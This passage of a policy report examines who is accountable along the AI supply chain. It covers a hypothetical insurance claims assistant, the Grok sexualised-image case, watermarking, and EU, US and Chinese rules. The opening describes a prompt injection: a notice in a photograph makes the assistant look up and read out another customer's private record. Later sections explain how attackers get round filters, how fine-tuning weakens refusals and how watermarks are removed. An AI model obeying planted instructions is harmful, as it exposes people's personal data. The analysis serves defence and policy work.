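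The software firm's filter checks the typed message and finds nothing wrong. The model reads the notice in the photograph and requests the second policy through the lookup tool. The tool uses an account that can read every policy, so the database returns the record. The assistant then reads out a woman's name, address and claims history.

Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its wide access on behalf of someone who has much less. CapLite would not solve this problem, because it is designed to treat the person making the request as trusted and does not restrict whose records the model can look up.

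| Firm | Could have prevented it by | Could have detected it by | Could have limited it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to disregard orders in images | Testing for this before release | Warning integrators of known weaknesses |
| Vehicle specialist | Preserving that training during fine-tuning | Repeating the developer's tests | Withdrawing a version that failed |
| Cloud company | Filtering text in images, if its contract included this | Noticing many similar requests | Suspending the software firm's key, which would stop the whole service |
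| Software firm | Tying every lookup to the logged-in customer | Raising an alert when a lookup concerned someone else's policy | Returning only the details needed for the task |
| Insurer | Refusing to connect the assistant to full records | Investigating complaints and reviewing conversations | Switching off the lookup and warning the woman |

The developer, the specialist and the cloud company could have made the disclosure less likely, but the software firm could have prevented it whatever the model did. It could have taken the customer's identity from the login instead of letting the model supply a policy number. This would also block a customer legitimately helping an elderly parent, so the insurer would need to decide how one person can authorise another.

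The restriction would also help the software firm detect attacks. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their methods, so failed tool calls can give early warning. If the man tried several notices before one worked, each refused lookup would appear in the log.

### What small integrators need from their suppliers

A small software firm may reasonably object that it lacks both the skill and the access to carry out these duties. It cannot inspect the model or the cloud company's filters, and David C observes that even experienced web developers do not understand prompt injection well. Bunq, a large bank, had outside specialists find the weakness in its assistant.

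But no supplier further up the chain could have judged that weakness properly without knowing how Bunq's application worked. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know that a stranger can send text to the model for €0.02, or that a policy number gives access to a customer's full record. The integrator has to know these things to build the application. Some of the necessary skills are also familiar. Restricting a database lookup to the logged-in customer is ordinary web security, and the insurer already has rules about what its call-centre staff may see and pay.

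What the integrator lacks is information about the parts it did not build. Its suppliers could provide:

- from the developer, attack success rates for text, images, documents and audio, with the number of attempts, the standing instructions used and results with and without filters
- from the fine-tuner, the same results after its training
- from the host, a list of the filters it runs and the kinds of content each can read, access to logs for individual requests, and notice before any of this changes

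Anthropic has already published attack success rates for its Chrome extension, both for the model alone and with added safeguards. Those figures are for browsing, so the software firm would still have to test its own assistant with photographs and recordings that contain planted instructions.

If the firm cannot run such tests or restrict the lookup, it can leave out the lookup tool. The assistant could still collect the photograph and the customer's account of the accident, and a claims handler could open the policy.

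## Generated images, audio and video: filtering, marking and tracing

The claims assistant returns a generated picture of the customer's car with the damaged parts coloured in. A similar image generator could add a dent to an undamaged car or undress a person in a photograph. Filters are meant to stop a service from producing harmful images, audio and video. Provenance marking adds a watermark or signed record showing that content came from AI, which helps people recognise and trace what the service does produce.

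### From request to publication

A request filter can examine a user's message and any uploaded photograph before the model generates anything. If a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image service to remove her clothes, the filter can block the request, but he can reword it and try again. Some requests are also hard to judge from the words alone. "Get her ready for the beach" could be harmless or abusive, depending on the photograph.

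If the request passes, the model generates the image. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests or kept sexual images out of its training data, but a fine-tuner can weaken either protection. An output filter then checks the image itself, so clever wording does not help the man at this point. The filter can look for nudity or estimate whether the person is a child, but it cannot determine whether she consented. A service can avoid this problem by refusing to make any sexual image from a photograph of a real person.

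A video filter has to check many frames as well as the soundtrack. Live speech is even harder to filter, because the listener starts hearing it before the model has finished producing it.

A good filter can still let through many abusive images on a large service. If users request a million abusive images and the filters block 99% of them, 10,000 get through. The service therefore also needs to watch for accounts that repeatedly request such images and to act quickly on complaints.

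The service can then add a watermark and a signed record of the image's origin. The man downloads the image and posts it on a social network, which may check it again, label it or refuse to show it.

| Step | Who can act | Who can undo or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Request filter | Host or integrator | A user who rewords the request, or anyone who runs the model without the filter |
| Generation | Developer, through training | A fine-tuner, including one who makes an adapter |
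| Output filter | Host or integrator | Anyone who runs the model without the filter |
| Watermark | Developer if it is built into the model, otherwise host or integrator | An operator who leaves it out, or a person who edits the file |
| Signed record | The firm with the signing key, usually the host or integrator | Anyone who takes a screenshot, or a platform that removes the record |
| Display | Social network or other platform | A user who posts the file elsewhere |

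### Watermarks and signed metadata

An invisible watermark changes the pixels or the sound itself. In a simple version, the service adds a secret pattern to the brightness of an image's pixels:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + αwᵢ

Here *xᵢ* is the original brightness of pixel *i*, *wᵢ* is either +1 or −1 at random, and α is the strength of the watermark. Someone who has the pattern can calculate a score over all *n* pixels:

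s = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(x′ᵢ − m)

where *m* is the average brightness of the image. In an unmarked image, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel and the score is close to zero. In a marked image, it is close to α.

Suppose the image has one million pixels, α is 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and brightness has a standard deviation of 50. The score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 50 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.05, so a marked image scores about 20 standard deviations above zero. If someone crops away half the image, the margin is still about 14 standard deviations, provided the detector can line up the pattern with what remains. But if compression removes nine-tenths of the pattern's strength, the margin falls to two, which about one unmarked image in 44 would reach by chance.

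Modern watermarks generally use trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but they face the same trade-off. A stronger mark is more likely to survive editing but also more likely to be seen or heard.

Signed metadata is attached to a file without changing the picture or sound. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are called Content Credentials. The firm that signs the file records that AI made it, and often which system and when. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and signs the record with a private key. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If someone has changed the picture or sound, the hash no longer matches.

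Forging that firm's signature requires the key, but anyone can remove the record. A screenshot contains the picture without its metadata, so it looks like any other unsigned image. The signature proves only who signed the record, so the viewer still has to trust that firm.

Metadata and watermarks fail in different circumstances. Metadata can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads a file, as Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a summary of draft EU rules, explains. Watermarks are meant to survive compression, resizing and changes of format.

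In an October 2025 test, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only one told users that the video was not real. Even if a developer signs a file correctly, the credentials are useless to most viewers when the platform ignores them.

Watermarks are more vulnerable to deliberate attack. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, first released in 2023, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added noise to marked images and reconstructed them with a generative model, which removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by RivaGAN, a watermark that had resisted earlier attacks. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarking methods and found that none survived every kind of distortion they tried. These were research methods,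 and the results may not apply to every commercial watermark, but they are good reason not to rely on a watermark to catch someone determined to remove it.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X, where users could ask it for an image in a reply and its account would post the result publicly. Grok gained new picture-editing features in late December 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. Users soon found that it would turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that the people shown included celebrities, politicians and apparently minors.

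In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based the estimate on a sample of Grok's images. The true number could be higher or lower, but the harm was clearly widespread.

Simple text prompts were enough to produce the images, so users did not need to get around a strong request filter. The output filter, if there was one, also let the images through, and X displayed them. Effective checks at any of these steps could have stopped many of the images. Vergnolle argues that the guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, but this is her opinion and courts have not yet tested it. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people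 for most of 2025.

X first directed its response at users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that at the start of January, X's Safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 9, xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, but the service could still produce illegal images.

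On January 14, about two weeks after the images began to spread, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Such a restriction on output is of limited use if users can still reach the model by another route, and BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* cites a Politico report that X's changes did not apply to users of Grok's built-in assistant.

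Removing existing images was a separate problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission also began an investigation that month under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December. The UK and Irish data protection authorities also opened formal investigations.

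Other cases are testing who should be held responsible for the images. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Later that month, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

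The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. According to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026), the defendants include SpaceX, another Musk company and now the parent. The states argue that Musk's businesses avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (complaints summarised in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Both the user and the company can be at fault. A user who asks for an abusive image is responsible for asking, but only the company can stop its service from making the same kind of image for thousands of other people.

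### One group in control of every step

In the claims assistant, a fault can persist because the firm that sees it cannot repair it. Musk's group, by contrast, trained the model, ran it, built the application and operated the network that displayed the images, so it could have changed the training, added filters, removed posts or switched off image editing without asking another company.

Common ownership also removed some outside checks. A separate social network, with its own reputation and legal position to protect, might have refused to connect to Grok until xAI supplied test results for uploaded photographs, or disconnected it when the first complaints arrived. When one group owns both, that pressure has to come from a safety team with the power to delay a product, or from outside authorities.

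The DSA was supposed to provide some of this pressure by making X assess its own risks. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had produced mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the company can decide which features to assess, a regulator may learn about a risk only after it has harmed people.

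Common ownership does make it easier for a regulator to know whom to pursue. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the European Commission's AI Office sole authority to enforce the Act against providers of AI systems whose model comes from the same corporate group, with some exceptions, and against providers of AI systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X appears to fit both descriptions. For the claims assistant, authority could rest with a national regulator, which might have to gather evidence from four or five firms.

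### The EU ban on nudification systems

Since December 2, 2026, the amended AI Act has also banned certain systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, often called nudification apps, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* attributes it to the Council of the EU and the European Parliament.

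The Act treats the provider and the deployer of a system differently. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose
- the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse

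A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary advertisements does not break the ban, though the generator's provider may.

The second case is the relevant one for general-purpose services such as Grok. The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including cleaning training data, refusal training, request and output filters, detection of abusive accounts and a way to report images. Under that text, their adequacy depends partly on whether they prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A provider therefore cannot comply just by having a filter that people can easily get round.

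The ban would not cover everything that happened on X. For adults, it applies to realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. The regulation excludes partly nude images that show neither. Many Grok users asked for pictures of women in bikinis, which could be humiliating and still fall outside the ban. Other laws may apply to such images, but a filter designed only to satisfy the ban would let them through.

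Open models are also hard to fit into these rules. A provider can watch for misuse and change the filters on a system it runs through a website, but not on copies people have downloaded. Under the regulation, corrective measures should take account of how the provider released the system. It is less clear whether loading an adapter like those shared on Civitai counts as a significant technical modification. If it does, the original provider may not be responsible for the result under the second test.

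Enforcement has barely begun. On December 3, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing such apps from spreading on their platforms. Those companies can make the apps much harder to find, even when an app's developer is anonymous or outside Europe. The DSA can help because it applies to platforms, but it may not cover a standalone nudification app, according to Tech Policy Press.

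### Marking duties under the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that generated or manipulated images, audio, video and text carry detectable, machine-readable marks. Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, so a watermark that only software can read is not enough to meet this requirement.

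Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to comply with the marking duty, which now applies to old and new systems. Content made before August 2 does not need to be marked retroactively. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) place the marking duty on the provider of the finished AI system. A firm that supplies only the underlying model has no duty under Article 50, though the guidelines encourage it to build marking into the model. The provider of the system may rely on that marking but must still be able to show that it meets the legal requirements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court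 of Justice can give a final interpretation.

This could give the insurer more responsibility than it expects. If it commissioned the claims assistant and offers it to customers under its own name, it is probably the provider, even though it has never worked on the model. It would have to ask the software firm whether the pictures carry marks, whether those marks survive when a customer forwards a picture, and how someone can check for them. The provider must offer a means of detecting the marks as well as marking the pictures.

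The guidelines allow an exception for content that people consume immediately and nobody records, if marking is technically infeasible and the listener knows that the content comes from AI. An insurer that keeps recordings of calls in case of complaints could not rely on this exception for the assistant's spoken answers.

A social network that only displays other people's content is not a deployer, according to the guidelines. The guidelines strongly encourage it to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require this. A platform that builds an AI system into its service, as X does with Grok, can also be a provider. An individual who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons has no labelling duty under the Act, even if they post it on social media. The provider of the system still has to mark the file.

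On June 10, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that firms can use to show that they comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the code has since been officially confirmed as adequate. Providers that sign it agree to use both digitally signed metadata and invisible watermarks. Logging and fingerprinting, which stores a value calculated from each output for later comparison, are optional. *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), by the news media standards body IPTC, notes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata, although the code does not name it.

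Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code asks for several methods because no single one is currently good enough for images, audio and video. This is sensible given the test results. A watermark may remain after an upload removes the metadata, while signed metadata can show more clearly where an intact file came from. Someone trying to hide a file's origin could still remove both.

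### California's AI Transparency Act

California assigns duties to more parties in the supply chain. Its AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, became law in 2024. Assembly Bill 853 amended it in October 2025 and delayed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The Act covers images, audio and video, but not text.

The main duties fall on a company that produces a generative AI system with more than one million monthly users and makes it publicly accessible in California. Where technically feasible and reasonable, the company must embed a hidden disclosure in the content that gives the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also let users add a visible label and provide a free tool for checking whether its system made a file. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day in violation counts separately.

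If the company licenses its system to another firm, the contract must require that firm to keep the system's ability to add disclosures. If the company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This gives the company a reason to check what licensees do with its system. But the rule depends on the company finding out about the removal, which is much easier when it runs the system itself than when the licensee has a copy.

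The 2025 amendment added duties for two kinds of platform from January 1, 2027. A site that offers generative AI systems' source code or weights for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required disclosures. Large social networks, file-sharing services, messaging platforms and search engines must look for standard provenance data, show users when it is present and avoid knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must give buyers the option of recording where authentic content came from.

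| Link in the chain | EU Article 50 | California's Act as amended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that supplies only a model | Encouraged to build in marking | Duties if what it produces counts as a system with over one million monthly users |
| Firm that offers the application | Must mark content if it is the system's provider | If a licensee, must keep the ability to add disclosures |
| Site offering weights for download | No marking duty for model components alone | May not knowingly offer systems that omit disclosures, from 2027 |
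| Social network | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must show provenance data and not knowingly remove it, from 2027 |

California's rule for social networks addresses the failure that the Washington Post found, and the EU's Article 50 has no equivalent. But the EU's rule for providers has no minimum number of users, so it can apply to the insurer's assistant.

### Who should do the marking

There is a good case for asking the model developer to do the marking. One developer can build a watermark that thousands of integrators use, and many of those integrators could not design a reliable one. A single marking method for each model also makes detection simpler. The EU's code of practice recommends building the watermark into the model, according to PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm.

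Where the developer puts the watermark makes a large difference once others can download the model. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, point out that the original watermark in Stable Diffusion was a separate step after generation, which anyone could disable by removing a single line of code. Their alternative trains part of the generator so that every image it produces carries the mark. This prevents accidental omission and makes deliberate removal harder, but somebody with the weights can still retrain or replace that part, just as fine-tuners can undo other safeguards.

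Whoever runs an open model ultimately decides whether its images carry a mark. This supports the EU's decision to place the duty on the firm that offers the finished system, which a regulator can usually identify. Developers should still bear some responsibility, because a small software firm would struggle to add a robust watermark if nobody supplies one. A developer that releases an image model should include a working watermark and a detector, and the firm offering the application should be required to keep the watermark switched on and test it.

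Neither duty applies to a person who runs an altered model at home and posts the results anonymously. California's rule for download sites may make unmarked models harder to find, but many people already have copies on their computers. A platform can look for signs of AI generation in unmarked files and can remove an abusive image without knowing how someone made it.

Marking would also have done little for the people in the Grok images. Viewers could often see that Grok had made the images, because Grok's own account posted them. A mark might have helped investigators trace copies on other sites, but the victims needed the service to refuse the request or X to remove the image. According to the European Commission's guidelines, an AI label has no effect on whether an image is illegal.

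The insurer should be equally careful not to treat a missing mark as proof that a photograph is real. If a customer sends the claims assistant a photograph of a dented door, a valid AI watermark on the image gives a claims handler good reason to ask questions, but the dent could still be fake if there is no mark.

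## How regulation and liability law divide duties along the chain

Besides the marking duties and the nudification ban, the EU's AI Act imposes duties that depend on a firm's legal role. Separate liability laws determine who must compensate people who are hurt. Neither set of rules matches the usual division between developers, hosts, fine-tuners and integrators. For example, the specialist in vehicle damage may have no duties under the AI Act for its fine-tuned model but still have to compensate a driver whom the model misled.

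### Roles under the AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the finished systems built on them. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The model's provider is the firm that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name.

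A finished system has its own provider and usually a deployer, the organisation that uses it professionally. In the claims assistant, the developer is the model's provider. If the software firm sells the assistant under its own brand, it is the system's provider and the insurer is the deployer. If the assistant carries the insurer's name, the insurer is probably both provider and deployer.

An integrator can also become the provider of a model it did not train. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model providers, this happens when a software firm builds a model into a product and sells the product in the EU, even though the model's developer has clearly ruled out any use there. A small firm that downloads a model without reading its licence could therefore take on a large developer's documentation duties.

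*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains the Act's division of duties mainly by the principle that the more a firm controls the design or use of AI, the more it should do to prevent harm. This principle fits the developer and the insurer fairly well, but it fits the host badly, because the host controls a great deal and the Act gives it no role of its own.

### What a model provider must tell other firms

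Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy
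- its release date, means of distribution and licence
- its architecture, number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider selected and cleaned it

The list does not include test results. A model provider must record its evaluation results in a separate set of documents, which it gives to the EU's AI Office on request. The AI Office can therefore demand figures on how often a model refuses harmful requests made through photographs, but nothing in Annex XII expressly entitles the software firm to them. The firm could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without these figures. That seems a good argument, but it relies on the general wording of Article 53.

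A firm that receives poor documentation can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The firm must give reasons for its complaint, and it may hesitate to report a supplier it cannot easily replace.

Article 53 also covers only general-purpose models. If the claims assistant used a separate network just to transcribe speech, that network might be too narrow to count as one, and its supplier would then owe the software firm nothing under this article.

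Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must make public the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires an extra fee above a certain number of users. Teichmann explains the exemption by the developer's loss of control after release, while the European Commission says that open models support research and are already fairly transparent. The Commission's reasons seem to fit the rule better, since a developer that releases weights under a research-only licence loses just as much control but gets no exemption.

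### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 also requires the provider to test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

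A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computation suggests. It cannot avoid the extra duties by citing the model's safeguards, because the Commission classifies the model by what it could do without those safeguards. This is sensible, since fine-tuning can weaken them.

The developer has the legal duty to protect physical infrastructure even when a cloud company owns the computers, so it has to secure the cloud company's cooperation by contract. The guidelines count the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, so the developer would also need the cloud company to report a break-in promptly.

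All of these duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a recall and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In October, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that about three weeks after its powers began, the Commission sent several companies requests for information. He cited a press report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among them. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office generally starts with technical discussion and keeps its formal powers in reserve.

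### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

The Act's heaviest duties for finished systems apply to high-risk uses. Annex III lists some of these, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Others involve AI that serves a safety function in a regulated product, such as a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, design the system for human oversight and assess whether it conforms to the Act before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

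The claims assistant is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers insurance AI only when it assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and this assistant handles car damage claims. But Annex III also lists systems that infer people's emotions from their voices or faces, so the assistant would become high-risk if it began scoring how nervous a caller sounded.

Article 25 sets out three ways in which another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

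- it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- it substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
- it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

If the software firm sells its assistant for collecting accident details and an insurer starts using it to set health premiums, the insurer becomes the provider and the software firm stops being one for that use. Until this year, the Act contained less detail on what the software firm then had to do. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk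 one, and many suppliers will probably add this to their terms.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
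| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |
| General-purpose models already on the market before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2027 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are meant for public authorities. What counts as a significant change is unclear when a service's parts change every few weeks. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) discusses a similar difficulty with the rule that a substantially modified system needs a new assessment. In its hypothetical example, a credit-advice chatbot passes its assessment, then its operator rebuilds the collection of documents it searches. The rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%, but nobody has to reassess the chatbot because the model's weights are the same. An edited system prompt or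 a new adapter could have a similar effect.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces such problems to three assumptions in the Act's design: that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each firm has a distinct role. The paper is about agents, which act with little supervision, but all three assumptions already fit poorly with an assistant that looks up policies and opens claims.

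### Where a pure host fits

A cloud company that only runs another firm's model is not normally its provider. In the guidelines' example, a developer that uploads its model to another firm's repository remains the provider. The host is not an ordinary deployer either, since it does not use the finished system for its own purposes. The Act's distributor role covers only those who supply AI systems, and a bare model is not a system.

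Changing the model may not make the host subject to the Act either. A host that compresses a model does no further training, so it would not meet the Commission's numerical test for becoming a model provider, even if the compressed version made more errors on photographs.

The main rule that applies to hosts is Article 25(4). It requires anyone who supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Hosting a model is surely such a service. The Digital Omnibus added breaches of this article to the list of infringements that can lead to a fine, so a cloud company could eventually be fined for refusing such an agreement.

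This does not help the insurer if its claims assistant is not high-risk. For an insurer in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a 2022 regulation on the financial sector's use of technology, is more useful. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the insurer rights of access, inspection and audit. The act was written for computer systems in general, so the insurer would have to ask specifically about compression, filters and model versions.

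### The one-third test for modified models

A fine-tuner becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modification should use more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. This test is still current, since the Commission's FAQ repeats it and the Digital Omnibus did not change the articles it is based on.

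For many language models, the guidelines accept this estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*C* is the training computation in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Suppose the claims assistant's base model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

One third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose the vehicle specialist trains the whole model on 50,000 captioned photographs, each worth 1,500 tokens, and goes through the set three times. That makes 225 million tokens:

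6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.25 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The specialist would need about 22,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Because *P* is the same in both calculations, the test depends only on the number of tokens. The specialist would need 5 trillion tokens, or more than a billion photographs.

If a fine-tuner cannot estimate how much computation the original model took, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The specialist's fine-tuning would use about 1/3,000 of the lower threshold. When the specialist trains through a developer's interface, the developer may count as the one making the change because it controls the weights.

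A firm whose changes are large enough to make it the provider of the modified model must document only those changes and any new training data, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the firm also takes on the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

The test is weak because computation is a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning on the small datasets that weakened safeguards in audio models and image generators would take far less than one third of the computation used in the original training. Teichmann wants guidance that considers how far the model's behaviour has changed and whether the fine-tuner has given it a high-risk use.

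The Commission has reasons to base the test on computation, which is easy to estimate before training starts. A test based on behaviour would require every fine-tuner to run safety evaluations to find out whether the law applied. A low threshold would also cover thousands of small firms. The Commission expects few modifiers to meet the threshold at present and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

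Even so, the result for the claims assistant is hard to defend, because the AI Act requires nobody to check whether the specialist's training has weakened the model's refusals. The specialist is not a model provider, and the developer has no duty to test a version someone else made. The assistant's provider has to mark its pictures and tell customers they are dealing with AI, but it does not have to carry out the risk management in Article 9 because the assistant is not high-risk. A limited duty on fine-tuners to repeat the developer's safety tests and publish the results would close much of this gap without making every fine-tuner a model provider.

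### American laws on large developers

Three US states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers firms that have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

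New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

The audits could give outsiders a regular check that, unlike the current evaluations inside Anthropic and OpenAI, does not depend on the developer's invitation. But the laws concern catastrophic risks, which California's defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An assistant that misjudges one broken wheel falls far outside that definition. The vehicle specialist, the software firm and the insurer have no duties under these laws, and neither does a cloud company that trains no frontier model.

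### China's rules for service providers

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, concentrate duties on the firm that offers a service to the public. That firm is legally responsible as the producer of the generated content. It must use training data and base models from lawful sources. If the firm finds illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting that content, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of the algorithms.

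Under China's generative AI measures, a Chinese insurer with a public claims assistant could not defend itself to a regulator by blaming its model supplier. The supplier may have the same duties, because the measures also cover firms that provide generative AI through a programming interface. A tool used only by the insurer's claims handlers would be exempt.

This approach gives the authorities an obvious firm to contact and still lets them see where the model came from. Since 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required applications built on a registered model to display that model's name and filing number. But the firm facing the public may be unable to do what the law requires. For example, an insurer that uses a model through another company's interface can block an answer but cannot retrain the model.

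### Compensation for injured people

Regulators can fine a firm or order it to change a product, while liability law can compensate an injured driver. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether the 1985 directive covers software.

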